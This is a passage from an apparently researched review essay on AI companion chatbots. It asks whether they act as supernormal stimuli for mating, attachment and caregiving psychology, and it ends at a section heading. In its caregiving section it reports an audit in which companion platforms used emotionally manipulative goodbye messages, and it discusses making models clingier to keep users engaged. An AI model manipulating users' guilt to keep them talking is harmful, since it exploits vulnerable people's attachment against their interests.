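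If this is how men come to use AI girlfriends, the chatbot isn't a supernormal stimulus as a mate. Men respond to it less strongly than to a real woman and choose it because it is certain to accept them. A supporter of the supernormal-stimulus view could reply that a partner's interest is itself a natural cue, which the chatbot exaggerates. Bruni (2026), in *Artificial companions shape embodied desire and human attraction*, describes human desire as including a wish to be desired, but also ties that wish to the risk of rejection. If people value being wanted because the other person could have rejected them, they should value a chatbot's interest less, since it shows interest in every user.

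Popelka and her co-authors say that much of the evidence is indirect and that many of their claims are meant to guide research. Their review is best read as a list of hypotheses. The hypothesis about guaranteed acceptance is probably the most plausible.

### Popelka's survey

Popelka also surveyed 2,312 people in Switzerland and Germany about their use of services that offer a girlfriend experience. She told Swissinfo that more than 183 of them, about 8%, had committed themselves to a virtual partner. Swissinfo does not report how she recruited the participants.

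The 8% figure could depend heavily on how Popelka recruited participants. If she advertised on sites that sell such services, or mostly among single people, it would be a poor estimate for the population. She mentions that her research compared people who are single by choice with those who are not, so the sample may well contain many singles. Swissinfo presents the survey as part of "Outsourcing Love", but PsyPost describes that paper as a theoretical review, so the survey seems to be separate.

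A representative German survey suggests the true share is lower. Bitkom (2026), the country's digital industry association, questioned about 1,500 internet users aged 16 and over. Of those who use chatbots, 26% sometimes feel the AI is like a person they are close to, and 11% sometimes feel an emotional bond with it. Among men, 11% could imagine AI replacing real love for them. If so few men can imagine this, it would be surprising if 8% of all adults had already committed to a virtual partner, though some people may have one in addition to a human partner.

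### Attraction as a distance

People want many things in a partner and nobody has them all. To say whether a chatbot beats a person, we need to know how the mind combines the traits. The psychologist Daniel Conroy-Beam and his colleagues propose that it works like a measurement of distance. Each person has an ideal value for every trait, and attraction falls as a potential partner gets further from those ideals:

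d = √Σ(pᵢ − tᵢ)²

pᵢ is the ideal value of trait i, tᵢ is the partner's actual value, and Σ means the sum over all traits. Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones.

Conroy-Beam and Buss tested the distance rule against six others in a simulated population. Each of the 700 agents had 23 traits, a set of preferences and one rule for combining them. The rival rules included taking a weighted sum of traits, counting how many traits fell within an acceptable range, and picking mates at random. For 200 generations, agents paired up, had offspring in proportion to their fitness and passed on their rules. In all 50 runs the distance rule ended with the largest population, averaging 554 agents against 135 for the runner-up. One advantage was that it needs only one number per trait, which left fewer values for mutation to disrupt.

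This makes the distance rule a good candidate for what selection would produce, but the simulated agents could see every trait perfectly and never had affairs. The evidence from real couples is weaker. In a sample of 107 newlywed couples, people's spouses were closer to their ideals than 61% of the other possible partners. Random pairing would give about 50%, and simulated agents using the distance rule reached 87%. The researchers measured only personality, and they suggest that people may try harder to get what they want in age, looks or money.

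Conroy-Beam and colleagues later asked 14,487 people in 45 countries to rate their ideal and actual partners on five traits. The simulation with the distance rule again came closest to the human data. *What Is a Preference?*, which uses two samples of American couples, also found that preferences are best modeled as ideal values, with partners judged by their distance from them. But these studies looked at existing couples, who may have adjusted their ideals to match their partners. Conroy-Beam and Buss also mention speed-dating studies in which stated preferences hardly predicted whom people chose.

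### How a chatbot can win or lose

Suppose a woman rates traits from 1 to 7, and her ideals are 7 for kindness, 6 for looks and 6 for humour. A man she knows scores 5, 5 and 4, so his distance from her ideals is √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3. A chatbot with a well-drawn avatar scores 7, 6 and 5. It falls short only on humour, by 1, so its distance is 1. On these three traits, the chatbot matches her ideals much more closely than the man does.

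Adding physical presence to the comparison makes the man the closer match. Her ideal for this trait is 7, the man scores 7 and the chatbot scores 1. The man's overall distance from her ideal is still 3, but the chatbot's rises from 1 to √(1 + 36), or about 6.1.

The rule for combining traits also matters. The table shows three rules applied to the same scores. The third is a simplified version of the rule that counts acceptable traits. Here, a trait is acceptable if its score is within one point of the ideal.

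| Rule | Three traits | With physical presence added |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the ideals (lower is better) | Man 3.0, chatbot 1.0 | Man 3.0, chatbot 6.1 |
| Sum of the scores (higher is better) | Man 14, chatbot 18 | Man 21, chatbot 19 |
| Number of acceptable traits (higher is better) | Man 1, chatbot 3 | Man 2, chatbot 3 |

The chatbot still wins under the third rule when physical presence is included, because failing completely on one trait counts against it no more than falling just short.

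Under the distance rule, the man wins as long as physical presence counts for more than about a fifth as much as kindness. If we multiply the squared difference in presence by a weight w, the chatbot's squared distance is 1 + 36w and the man's is 9, so they are equal when w is about 0.22. With equal weights, the chatbot would draw level if its presence score rose to about 4.2 out of 7, which a text chatbot surely can't reach but a robot might. Bruni similarly distinguishes text chatbots, which depend on the user's imagination, from voices or avatars, which add tone and simulated gaze, and robots, which add movement and touch.

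Nobody knows how the mind treats a trait that is absent. Goetz and colleagues raise this problem for dating profiles, which carry no scent and contain only what their owners chose to show. The mind might discount this information as unreliable, or rely on it more heavily because there is nothing else to go on. If it discounts what a chatbot presents, something would always seem to be missing. If it relies on it more heavily, users would judge the chatbot on the three traits and feel strongly attracted, at least while they are talking to it.

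The distance rule also predicts that attraction peaks at the ideal and falls beyond it, so the woman in the example would be less attracted to an avatar scoring 7 for looks than to one scoring 6. A chatbot can come closer to her ideal than any available man, but it gains nothing by exceeding it. Under a weighted sum, more of a good trait is always better. Questionnaires can't easily separate these rules for a trait like kindness, since many people's ideal is already at the top of the scale. Researchers could offer people chatbots that are kind, very kind and implausibly kind, and see whether attraction eventually falls.

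In the work on 45 countries, people whose traits are close to what the other sex wants tend to get partners who fit their own ideals better. This suggests that people with little choice of partners have the most to gain from a chatbot that accepts everybody, and should be the most tempted to use one. Yet when Willoughby and colleagues surveyed young Americans with partners, those who were married reported more use of romantic AI than those who were dating. A shortage of partners can't fully explain their use, and variety may matter more to them.

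### Augmented bodies, pornography and fictional characters

Writers who believe that human mating psychology responds to supernormal stimuli usually cite examples older than chatbots. Body modification fits the concept best, because high heels, padding and cosmetic surgery exaggerate a measurable feature, and an observer can compare the altered body with the natural one. In *High heels as supernormal stimuli* (2013), Paul Morris and colleagues showed people moving points of light that traced women's walks. Viewers rated the walks as more attractive when the women wore heels than when they wore flat shoes. This is good evidence of a stronger response to an exaggerated cue, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots, because a woman in heels is still a woman who can return a viewer's interest.

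Pornography is a closer parallel because it offers a substitute for a partner. In *Is Internet Pornography Causing Sexual Dysfunctions?*, Park, Wilson and colleagues (2016) argue that its limitless novelty can condition men's arousal to features that no real partner can match. They point to a rise in erectile problems among young men. In a 2001–2002 survey, about 13% of European men aged 40 to 80 reported such problems. Free pornographic video sites appeared in 2006. In 2011, researchers using the same yes-or-no question found rates of 14% to 28% among European men aged 18 to 40.

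The timing is suggestive, but many other things changed in that decade, and the two surveys covered different countries as well as different ages. Surveys of young men in Norway, Portugal and Croatia found little correlation between how often they watched pornography and whether they had erectile problems. Park and colleagues call the researchers' conclusion premature, partly because the Portuguese men watched least and had the fewest problems. However, a comparison of three countries is weak support for a causal claim. Park and colleagues say the best test would be to ask men with sexual problems to stop watching. The three patients they describe, all servicemen, are too few to establish an effect.

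Park and colleagues think heavy pornography use can be an addiction, but this is disputed. The World Health Organization recognises compulsive sexual behaviour disorder but classes it as an impulse-control disorder, not an addiction. The supernormal-stimulus claim doesn't depend on who is right, because it is about whether men respond more strongly to pornography than to a partner, and a man could do so without any loss of control. The most relevant result that Park and colleagues cite is from a brain-imaging study of 19 compulsive users, 11 of whom said that their desire or erections had weakened with women but not with pornography. This fits the claim, but it relies on self-reports from men who were selected because their use was compulsive.

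Love for fictional characters is the closest precedent for love of a chatbot. In *Fictosexuality, Fictoromance, and Fictophilia*, Karhulahti and Välisalo (2021) analysed 71 online discussions with 1,667 messages, posted between 2009 and 2018. People in these discussions described lasting love or desire for characters from cartoons, novels and games. They knew the characters weren't real, and many found this painful.

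Supernormal stimuli were one of the study's five themes. Contributors said that fictional characters had perfect bodies and vivid personalities and always succeeded. One woman with a "very real, very nice boyfriend" wrote that pictures of her fictional crushes gave her butterflies, while kissing him did nothing for her. Her account is unusually good evidence because she had both a real partner and an imitation available, and she responded more strongly to the imitation. However, she was asking a forum for help with this, so we shouldn't assume she is typical.

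Emotional security was the most frequent point under this theme, since a character can't reject or disappoint anyone. Popelka and her colleagues make the same point about AI companions, and it raises the same difficulty, because safety from rejection could make up for a weaker attraction. In most cases the characters couldn't answer back, and people still fell in love with them. Such feelings therefore don't require a responsive partner, and a chatbot's replies may add less than its critics suppose. Dolan (2026), in *Psychology study sheds light on the phenomenon of waifus and husbandos*, reports newer research suggesting that attraction to fictional characters works through the same psychological mechanisms as relationships between people. That would explain how a character can engage human mating psychology, but an ordinary imitation would engage it too.

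### Women with AI boyfriends

Many women use AI partners, often in a form with little visual appeal, so their use is a serious test of the claim that AI companions are supernormal stimuli for evolved mating psychology. The review by Popelka and her colleagues is about virtual girlfriends, and people commonly picture the AI companion user as a lonely man.

Lai and Cheon (2026) report in *Fast-food Intimacy* that millions of people, mostly young women, are forming romantic connections with "With-you", an AI boyfriend on the Chinese social app Soul. The 16 users they interviewed were drawn at first by the boyfriend's constant availability and by freedom from social judgement. PsyPost's *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* covers a survey of 503 Chinese people, 321 of them women, who had been in a romance with a virtual character in the past year. That proportion is weak evidence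 about the wider population, because the researchers started with players of romance games, including "Mr. Love: Queen's Choice", and asked them to recruit others.

Sexual strategies theory is compatible with women using romance chatbots. If women evolved to look for a man who is willing to invest in them, they should respond to signs of it, such as patience, close attention and remembering what they said last week. Such attention used to be fairly reliable evidence because a man couldn't give it to several women at once, but a chatbot can give it to millions. Attention is perhaps the best candidate for a natural cue in the claim that chatbots are supernormal stimuli for mating psychology, because it is easy to measure and text alone can convey it. The chatbot exaggerates this sign of investment but provides no actual investment, as it can't earn money or look after a child.

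Some of the women's own reasons for using chatbots are not about attractiveness. *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark*, a study of posts on the Chinese site Douban, found that users tried out other communication styles and relationship roles with AI partners. About 10% specifically mentioned confidentiality and control. This gave them somewhere to experiment without the stigma of being single or the expectation that they would have children. These pressures come from a particular society, and a woman escaping them might choose a chatbot even if it were no more attractive than a man.

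Popelka offers another explanation, which she calls the "no-good-men-left" hypothesis: some women stop dating because no man meets their expectations, then find emotional fulfilment with an AI partner. She thinks men more often turn to AI out of frustration at being rejected. In both cases, people failed to find a partner they wanted, so a chatbot could appeal to them without being better than a good partner.

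Men and women seem to differ in how they view sex with machines. *Friends, Lovers or Nothing* describes an experiment in which participants read about either a sex robot or a platonic love robot. Men were more positive overall, and the type of robot made little difference to them. Women who read about the sex robot reported more jealousy and dislike. The researchers suggest that men may think of sex with a robot as masturbation, while women may think of it as cheating when a partner does it. The difference might instead reflect evolved preferences, though that is a less simple explanation.

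Counting male and female users of AI partners can't test evolutionary theory, because the theory can accommodate almost any sex difference in use. Researchers can explain greater use by men as a search for variety, and greater use by women as a search for commitment. *Sex and romance are close evolutionary bedfellows* (2026) even argues that romantic relationships matter more to men, because in a mostly monogamous species sexual relationships are generally romantic as well.

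A better test would measure which features each sex responds to. Researchers could give men and women the same chatbots, varying the avatar's looks, the number of characters available and how attentive the replies are. Sexual strategies theory predicts that men will respond more to looks and variety, and women more to attentiveness. *Is Dating Behavior in Digital Contexts Driven by Evolutionary Programs?*, a review of digital dating, similarly recommends testing evolutionary hypotheses directly on users of different kinds of digital sexual services.

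### Comparing chatbots with people

Only a few experiments have compared artificial partners with human ones, and they measured people's feelings about a partner without asking them to choose between the two. In *Flirting With or Through Media*, heterosexual men listened to flirtatious messages from either a voice assistant or a human speaking through a device. The men found the human more sexually attractive and more flirtatious, and felt more strongly that somebody was there.

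However, the men who heard the voice assistant had a stronger desire to hear more messages. People can want more of something without liking it more, and a company whose revenue depends on use may care more about the wanting. The men were also more interested in the technology when they heard the assistant, so they may simply have been curious. Curiosity should fade within weeks, but a single-session experiment can't show whether it did.

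The more recent *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* (2025) makes human and AI partners easier to compare. Participants answered ten questions from a set that psychologists use to make strangers feel close. They then read the answers of a "perfect match", whom the researchers described as either a human or an AI, and rated their closeness and romantic interest. This isolates the effect of believing that the partner is artificial. But participants didn't have to give up a date to take part, and someone who reports high interest in an AI match might still always prefer a human when both are available.

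Simulated romance also shows little sign so far of changing how people behave when they meet someone. *Virtually in Love* studied people who played romantic video games and then had them interact with a person working for the research team. Playing the games did not predict how they behaved. The test covered only games with scripted characters and one brief meeting, so it can't rule out an effect of talking to the same chatbot every night for a year.

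No published experiment appears to have given people a real choice between a chatbot and a willing human partner. Researchers could recruit single people and introduce each of them to a chatbot and to another participant who had already expressed interest, making clear which was which. Each person would have the same number of conversations with both over several weeks, then choose one of them for a final conversation. Because the human had already expressed interest, fear of rejection alone could not explain a preference for the chatbot. Running the experiment first by text and then face to face would show how much physical presence matters.

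## How chatbots engage the attachment and caregiving systems

People can care a great deal about an AI companion without feeling attracted to it. Attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain how infants bond with their parents, offers one explanation. It also predicts that people who are attached to a companion should grieve when a company changes or withdraws it. Researchers can test this prediction because companies sometimes do both.

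### From infants to adult partners

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby argued that attachment evolved because it helped children survive. *Human-AI attachment* (2026), a theoretical article on bonds with AI, summarises his 1969 view that people innately tend to pick out caregivers who are strong, intelligent and responsive, and to stay close to them when the world seems uncertain.

Children also form lasting expectations, based on how their caregivers treat them, about whether they deserve love and support and whether other people are reliable. Psychologists call these expectations internal working models. People carry them into later relationships, so attachment theory also applies to adults.

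In 1987 the psychologists Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver extended attachment theory to romance. The main difference from the bond between child and caregiver is that romantic partners take turns giving comfort. Other researchers have since applied the theory to pets, favourite possessions and God.

Four markers distinguish an attachment bond from simple liking:

- Proximity maintenance is a lasting wish to stay physically or psychologically close to the attachment figure.
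- Separation distress is sadness, longing or grief when the figure is absent or lost.
- A safe haven is a figure to whom someone turns for comfort when upset.
- A secure base is a figure whose support gives someone the confidence to explore, pursue goals and manage alone.

Frequent use does not by itself amount to attachment. Many people check a weather app every morning, but they don't seek it out when they are frightened or feel braver because they have it.

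### "Hyper attachment objects"

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a working paper from May, argues that users of AI companions show all four markers. He calls the companions "hyper attachment objects", meaning that they elicit especially strong attachment behaviour, and he attributes this to the features they combine. His comparison with other things to which people become attached looks like this, with a tick where the target has the feature at least in part:

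| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | People | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the individual | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Seems to understand feelings | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Available on demand | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Seems to have an inner life | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Affirms the individual's feelings | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Unlikely to judge or reject | | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Arouses a wish to give care | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

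Of the features compared, AI companions beat people on only two, availability and freedom from judgement, and pets have both. But no other attachment target combines these two with conversation. A dog is always pleased to see its owner but can't discuss the owner's divorce, and a friend who can discuss it may be asleep or tired of the subject.

The table lists features without measuring them, and De Freitas presents it as a comparison of ideal types. It also omits things that a person can do and a chatbot can't, such as holding someone's hand or driving them to hospital. Bowlby saw an attachment figure as above all a protector, so protection would be an obvious row to add, and people would easily do better than chatbots on it.

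De Freitas's first evidence for proximity maintenance comes from interviews with 14 Replika users, who talked to the app daily for anywhere from minutes to hours. Some kept it open while they worked, and others made it part of lunch or bedtime. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) cites a survey of 19 Replika users who averaged two to three hours a day. But people also spend hours a day on social media, so these habits could reflect an engaging app rather than a wish to be near someone.

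In a study by De Freitas and his colleagues, Replika users rated the companion as closer than strangers, acquaintances, colleagues and close friends, but not as close as a close family member. ChatGPT users rated the assistant below every human relationship. The family result matters most for the supernormal-stimulus claim, because attachment evolved around caregivers and a friend is a weaker natural cue. The study did not list romantic partners separately, although they are presumably the people most adults would turn to.

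The evidence that companions serve as a safe haven is mostly that users feel better after talking to them. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) mentions a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Experiments also find short-term relief from loneliness. However, a safe haven is somewhere a person goes because of distress, and few studies observe people turning to a chatbot when they are distressed. A study by Birnbaum and colleagues comes closer. According to *Trust, Anxious Attachment, and Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counseling*, it found that people in stressful circumstances wanted a robot's presence much as they seek out human attachment figures.

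De Freitas considers the secure base the marker with the most tentative support. He cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness chatbot grew to feel more connected to their university than students without one, and a survey in which 18% of teenagers used AI companions to practise social interactions. In another study, users who saw the companion as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with people. None of this research tested whether the companion makes people bolder. Researchers could check whether people attempt harder things, such as a difficult phone call, when they know the companion will be there afterwards.

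If an AI companion acts as a secure base, giving its users the confidence to go out and deal with people, they are getting one of the main benefits of attachment. That would strengthen De Freitas's case that the bond is a real attachment, but weaken the case that the companion is a supernormal stimulus in the stricter sense, which requires that the person loses the benefit.

### Grief after an update

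Separation distress has the best evidence of the four markers. *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (De Freitas et al., Nature Human Behaviour, 2026) provides most of it, by examining two occasions when a company abruptly changed a chatbot that many people were attached to.

In February 2023, Replika's parent company removed the app's erotic roleplay after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom experienced it as a romantic rejection. Another such change came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5. OpenAI had announced it in advance, but users found the new model colder and less flattering than GPT-4.

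The researchers analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each change. They classified each post as positive, negative or neutral, identified its main emotion, and noted any explicit mention of loss or mental health.

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
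| Share of attachment-loss posts that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss increased on both sets of forums. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". In both cases, signs of poor mental health and pleas for the old version were more common among users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to.

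The reaction was stronger among Replika users, which fits the app's focus on intimate relationships. But Replika users also lost a sexual feature without warning, while ChatGPT users had notice and lost some of the chatbot's warmth, so these two events alone can't show which difference mattered.

A rise in negative posts also doesn't mean the same people became sadder, because a change like this brings out users who seldom post. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users are self-selected and that the study detected words, not clinical conditions. He told Boles that some of the effect may come from what these users are like, such as having fewer friends offline. He still expects the average person to react similarly, but more mildly.

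People also complain loudly when a company removes something they have paid for, so the researchers needed to separate grief from annoyance. They asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion, and to imagine losing a pet or a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. Users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the companion than by losing the other things, but they expected to mourn it more than any of them except the pet. This is hard to explain as ordinary consumer frustration. In the study's controlled experiments, according to De Freitas, updates that disrupted an AI's perceived identity also triggered separation distress and not just disappointment.

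However, the mourning ratings did not include a human being. The companion's rating fell between those for a car and a dog. This supports De Freitas's claim that companions produce more attachment than other products, but it does not show whether anyone would mourn a chatbot as much as a friend.

Other research describes similar grief. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review, includes a Norwegian study based on interviews with 25 Replika users over time. Updates and technical faults damaged their trust and changed the character they knew, and some gave up the relationship. When the companion app Soulmate announced that it was closing, a researcher named Banks heard from dozens of users. Scientific American reports that they expressed deep grief, although none of them believed the chatbot was a real person. They told Banks, in effect,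 that their feelings about the connection were real.

An update can feel like a death to users even when the product still works. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that users picture the companion as a particular individual and can absorb small changes into that picture. On this account, when an update alters several of the traits by which they recognise the companion, they conclude that the individual has gone, and grieve. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, quotes a user who was grieving because the companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5". Another user said that GPT-5 had confirmed that it was not the same.

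This loyalty to an individual is typical of attachment, but a simple cue-based account does not easily explain it. A gull chick pecks at whichever red rod is in front of it. Similarly, if users responded only to constant availability and attention, an equally available replacement should have satisfied them fairly well. But GPT-5 was also colder, so users lost some of the cue as well as the character. Researchers could separate these effects by replacing a companion with one that is just as warm but has a different personality and none of the shared memories.

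### When the chatbot seems to need care

Attachment explains why someone would go to an AI companion for comfort. De Freitas proposes that the caregiving system explains why they may find it hard to leave. AI companions often talk about their own problems and feelings, which can engage this system and make users feel responsible for the companion.

A user who leaves a companion chatbot gives up a source of comfort. If the chatbot also expresses hurt or fear when the user says goodbye, leaving can feel like abandoning someone in need. De Freitas calls this caregiving-system capture and cites an audit in which all five major companion platforms used emotionally manipulative messages at this point. Celebrities can't exert this pressure because they don't direct their needs at individual fans.

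Caregiving could also lead to substitution, in which users give time, effort or affection to an AI companion instead of a person. De Freitas suggests that users give the AI care they would otherwise have given to somebody else. This differs from the usual explanations, which are that the companion satisfies the need for company or lets users avoid the unpredictability of people. De Freitas thinks older people who have lost family or pets may be especially vulnerable, as may adolescents, whose sensitivity to others develops faster than their impulse control.

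*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) analyses four traits in detail, including high attachment anxiety in the companion itself and a tendency to make users protective of it. It hypothesises that these two traits arise partly from training objectives that don't match what is good for the user.

Smith and colleagues, who study human relationships, point out that chatbots ask little of their users. Making sacrifices for a partner can be rewarding and can improve a relationship, but a chatbot has no tangible needs, so its requests are superficial. A user can satisfy a companion that says it is lonely by staying for another ten minutes. Caregiving may therefore be the behavior whose lost benefit is easiest to demonstrate, since comforting a chatbot, unlike comforting a child, helps nobody unless the chatbot has a welfare of its own.

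It is unknown whether simulated distress draws more care than real distress. It may not, given that cuckoo calls made male barn swallows bring less food. Some users may find a pleading chatbot irritating and close the app sooner.

De Freitas draws two predictions from his account, and no one has tested either yet. The first is that raising a user's attachment, through personalisation, repeated conversations or mutual disclosure, will make appeals at the moment of leaving more effective. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a companion that builds attachment or one that doesn't, then having half of each group receive an appeal when they say goodbye. The prediction would hold if the appeal kept the more attached users for longer, for example eight extra minutes rather than two.

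The second prediction is that guilt and a sense of responsibility will explain the link between using a companion and seeing less of other people, even after researchers account for comfort-seeking. This is harder to establish, because someone who has already drifted away from friends may start to feel responsible for a chatbot when it is the only company left. A study would need to follow users for months to see whether the guilt comes before the withdrawal.

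### Who bonds most

Psychologists describe adult attachment along two dimensions, anxiety and avoidance. People high in anxiety fear rejection and often seek reassurance, while people high in avoidance dislike depending on others or confiding in them. People low in both are securely attached. A chatbot could suit either kind of insecurity, since it can give people reassurance whenever they want it and lets them confide without depending on another person.

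Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio of Waseda University built a questionnaire, the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, to measure the same two dimensions in people's feelings about AI. Here, anxiety means wanting emotional reassurance from AI and fearing an inadequate response, while avoidance means discomfort with getting close to it. Waseda University's *Attachment Theory* (2025) reports that nearly 75% of participants turned to AI for advice and about 39% saw it as a constant, dependable presence, but adds that these findings don't show genuine emotional attachment. Researchers have since developed other measures, including an AI Attachment Scale validated on 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States (SMU, 2026).

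The evidence that anxious people bond more with chatbots is mixed. Dolan describes a study in which people with higher attachment anxiety reported more problematic use of chatbots, particularly if they tended to see AI as humanlike. But *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* found that neither attachment anxiety nor loneliness was related to how often people used chatbots or how much comfort they took from them. Both were related only to finding chatbots easier to deal with than people. Anxious people may find chatbots appealing without using them more often.

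*Trust, Anxious Attachment, and Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counseling* describes an experiment by Gillath and colleagues in which people with higher attachment anxiety trusted AI less. Participants' trust in AI fell when the researchers heightened their anxiety and rose when the researchers boosted their sense of security. The researchers asked about AI in general, not companions, but their results suggest that insecurity doesn't automatically push people towards AI.

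Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, looked more closely at avoidance by interviewing seven undergraduates who used ChatGPT several times a week and were in romantic relationships. Three described themselves as secure, three as avoidant and one as a mixture. All seven knew ChatGPT's limits. The secure students used it to sort out their thoughts before or alongside talking to their partners. The avoidant students used it to keep their feelings from their partners, and one called it "a crutch" for not having to be vulnerable with another person.

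The study had seven participants, who chose their own attachment style after a short briefing, so it can suggest patterns but not test them. None identified as anxious, the group that researchers worry about most. The avoidant students are still a useful complication, because they valued the chatbot for letting them confide without getting close, which is almost the opposite of a strong attachment.

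Lin and Hou also cite research in which 92.9% of participants showed companion-like behaviour in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. If people describe their own use this poorly, surveys may miss bonds that would be visible in chat logs.

The chatbot's own manner may matter too. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026) gave 32 language models a standard 36-item attachment questionnaire ten times each, counting an average above 4 on its 7-point scale as high. Twenty-six models scored as secure, and the other six, including GPT-4o, scored as preoccupied, meaning high in anxiety and low in avoidance. Because a language model can write in the style of a person with those traits, the scores describe how it tends to write, not whether it fears rejection.

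The labels also depend on tiny differences in score. GPT-4o scored 4.1 for anxiety and counted as preoccupied, while GPT-5.2 scored 4.0 and counted as secure. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the change that ChatGPT users mourned, anxiety fell from 4.1 to 2.8, but avoidance barely moved, from 2.2 to 2.3. On this measure, the new model was less needy and about as distant as the old one, even though users complained that it was cold. They may have missed some of the neediness, which would fit De Freitas's account of caregiving, although a questionnaire is a crude guide to how a model behaves in conversation.

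Zhou and colleagues also changed a model's attachment style with a written instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo's anxiety score rose from 4.7 to 6.9 when they told it to be preoccupied. In simulated conversations between friends or couples, one DeepSeek model scored 4.34 out of 5 overall with the preoccupied instruction and 3.87 without it. Language models did much of the chatting and grading, so this result needs repeating with human users. If it holds, a company that wanted a better-liked companion might make it clingier without intending to manipulate anyone.

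### Other explanations for the bond

Some psychologists doubt that people form true attachments to chatbots. Dolan reports on a review of 12 studies of people's involvement with robots and chatbots, led by Onour Impram of Marmara University and Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University. Impram and Szabo concluded that the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Researchers had often used "attachment" for what might be companionship, a habit or a sense that somebody is there.

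The review's set of studies was not exhaustive, the records of its original database search had been lost, and it covered work only up to 2025, before the published version of the mourning study appeared. But it identifies the main weakness in De Freitas's case. His evidence for the markers comes from different groups: routines from 14 interviews, grief from Reddit, and confidence from students with a wellness app. In an attachment bond, the same person should show all four markers towards the same companion, which is a stricter test than finding each marker in a different group.

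If people's bonds with chatbots are real, the attachment system may be working normally. Smith and colleagues start from a standard definition of close relationships, in which two partners influence each other strongly, often, in many ways and for a long time. Chatbots meet much of this definition, though the influence is mostly one-way and the shared activities are mostly talk. If people evolved to bond with whoever responds to them reliably, they could bond with a responsive chatbot without any exaggerated cue.

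Even a crude imitation can elicit attachment. Smith and colleagues recall that people who used ELIZA, a 1966 program that mostly rephrased what they typed, felt understood and asked for time alone with it. *Human-AI attachment* cites a study of nursing-home residents who became about as attached to Aibo, a robot dog, as to a living one. Aibo was surely a weaker cue than a real dog in almost every respect, and it did not elicit stronger attachment, so it was a successful decoy and not a supernormal stimulus.

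People may also use AI companions to compensate for unreliable relationships. De Freitas cites Lucas Keefer and colleagues, who found in 2012 that people become more attached to objects when those close to them seem unreliable. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* found repeated links between heavy or problematic chatbot use and loneliness, low self-esteem and insecure attachment. These links are consistent with compensation, but nearly everyone was measured only once, so the distress might have come before or after the chatbot use. Gillath's experiment is also some evidence against compensation, since insecurity reduced trust in AI.

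A third explanation starts from people's one-sided, or parasocial, bonds with celebrities and fictional characters. *Human-AI attachment* treats the bond with AI as a special case of these, in which the AI can answer but doesn't truly reciprocate. It suggests that people first expect the AI to be useful, then develop feelings about it, and finally form a stable mental picture of it.

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, the participants saw the generic chatbot differently from their own companions, but by the third week their views of the two had become significantly closer. If people come to see a generic chatbot the same way they see one they have customised for months, much of the bond may come from what they bring to it, and less from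 the strength of its cues. However, seeing two chatbots similarly doesn't mean being equally attached to both.

### How to tell the explanations apart

These explanations overlap, and more than one may be true of the same person. But they make different predictions about who will choose an AI companion over a person when upset, and about what would weaken the bond.

| Explanation | Who should turn to the companion first | What should weaken the bond |
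|---|---|---|
| Attachment working normally | People who find it at least as responsive as those around them | Less responsive replies |
| Compensation | People whose friends or partners seem unreliable | Reliable support from a person |
| One-sided bond | People who readily bond with media figures | A change of character, more than slower or vaguer replies |
| Supernormal stimulation | Even people who have a responsive person to hand | Bringing its responsiveness down to a human level |

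An experiment could recruit people who have both an established AI companion and a close friend or partner willing to take part. Before a stressful task, such as giving a speech, each participant could message one of them, knowing that either would answer within a minute. To test the safe haven function, the researchers would record whom participants chose and how quickly they calmed down. To test the secure base function, they would record whether participants then volunteered for a harder task. They could also vary the companion's attentiveness, from that of a typical friend to well beyond it, to see whether the preference for the companion keeps growing.

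Kirk and colleagues have already used suitable measures of separation distress. Their participants rated their sadness when conversations ended, and at the end of the study they could say goodbye to the AI or simply leave. Researchers could use the same measures with people who had spent the weeks of the study talking to a human stranger.

Availability is the hardest cue to test fairly. Chatbots are supposed to exaggerate it, but a fair comparison needs the person to be equally available, which removes the difference. An experiment could avoid this problem by letting the difference build up beforehand. For several weeks, the chatbot would answer at any hour and the friend only when free, as in ordinary life. On the day of the speech, both would be ready to reply. If people who trust their friends still turned to the chatbot first, its record of always answering would have given it an advantage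 that lasted even when the friend was available.

<!-- Editor: S7 (the preprint of the mourning paper) is not used above, because its note asks for your check before use. The closeness and mourning ratings and the controlled experiments are therefore told only as far as S3 and S8 report them. -->

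## A trial that varied how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship

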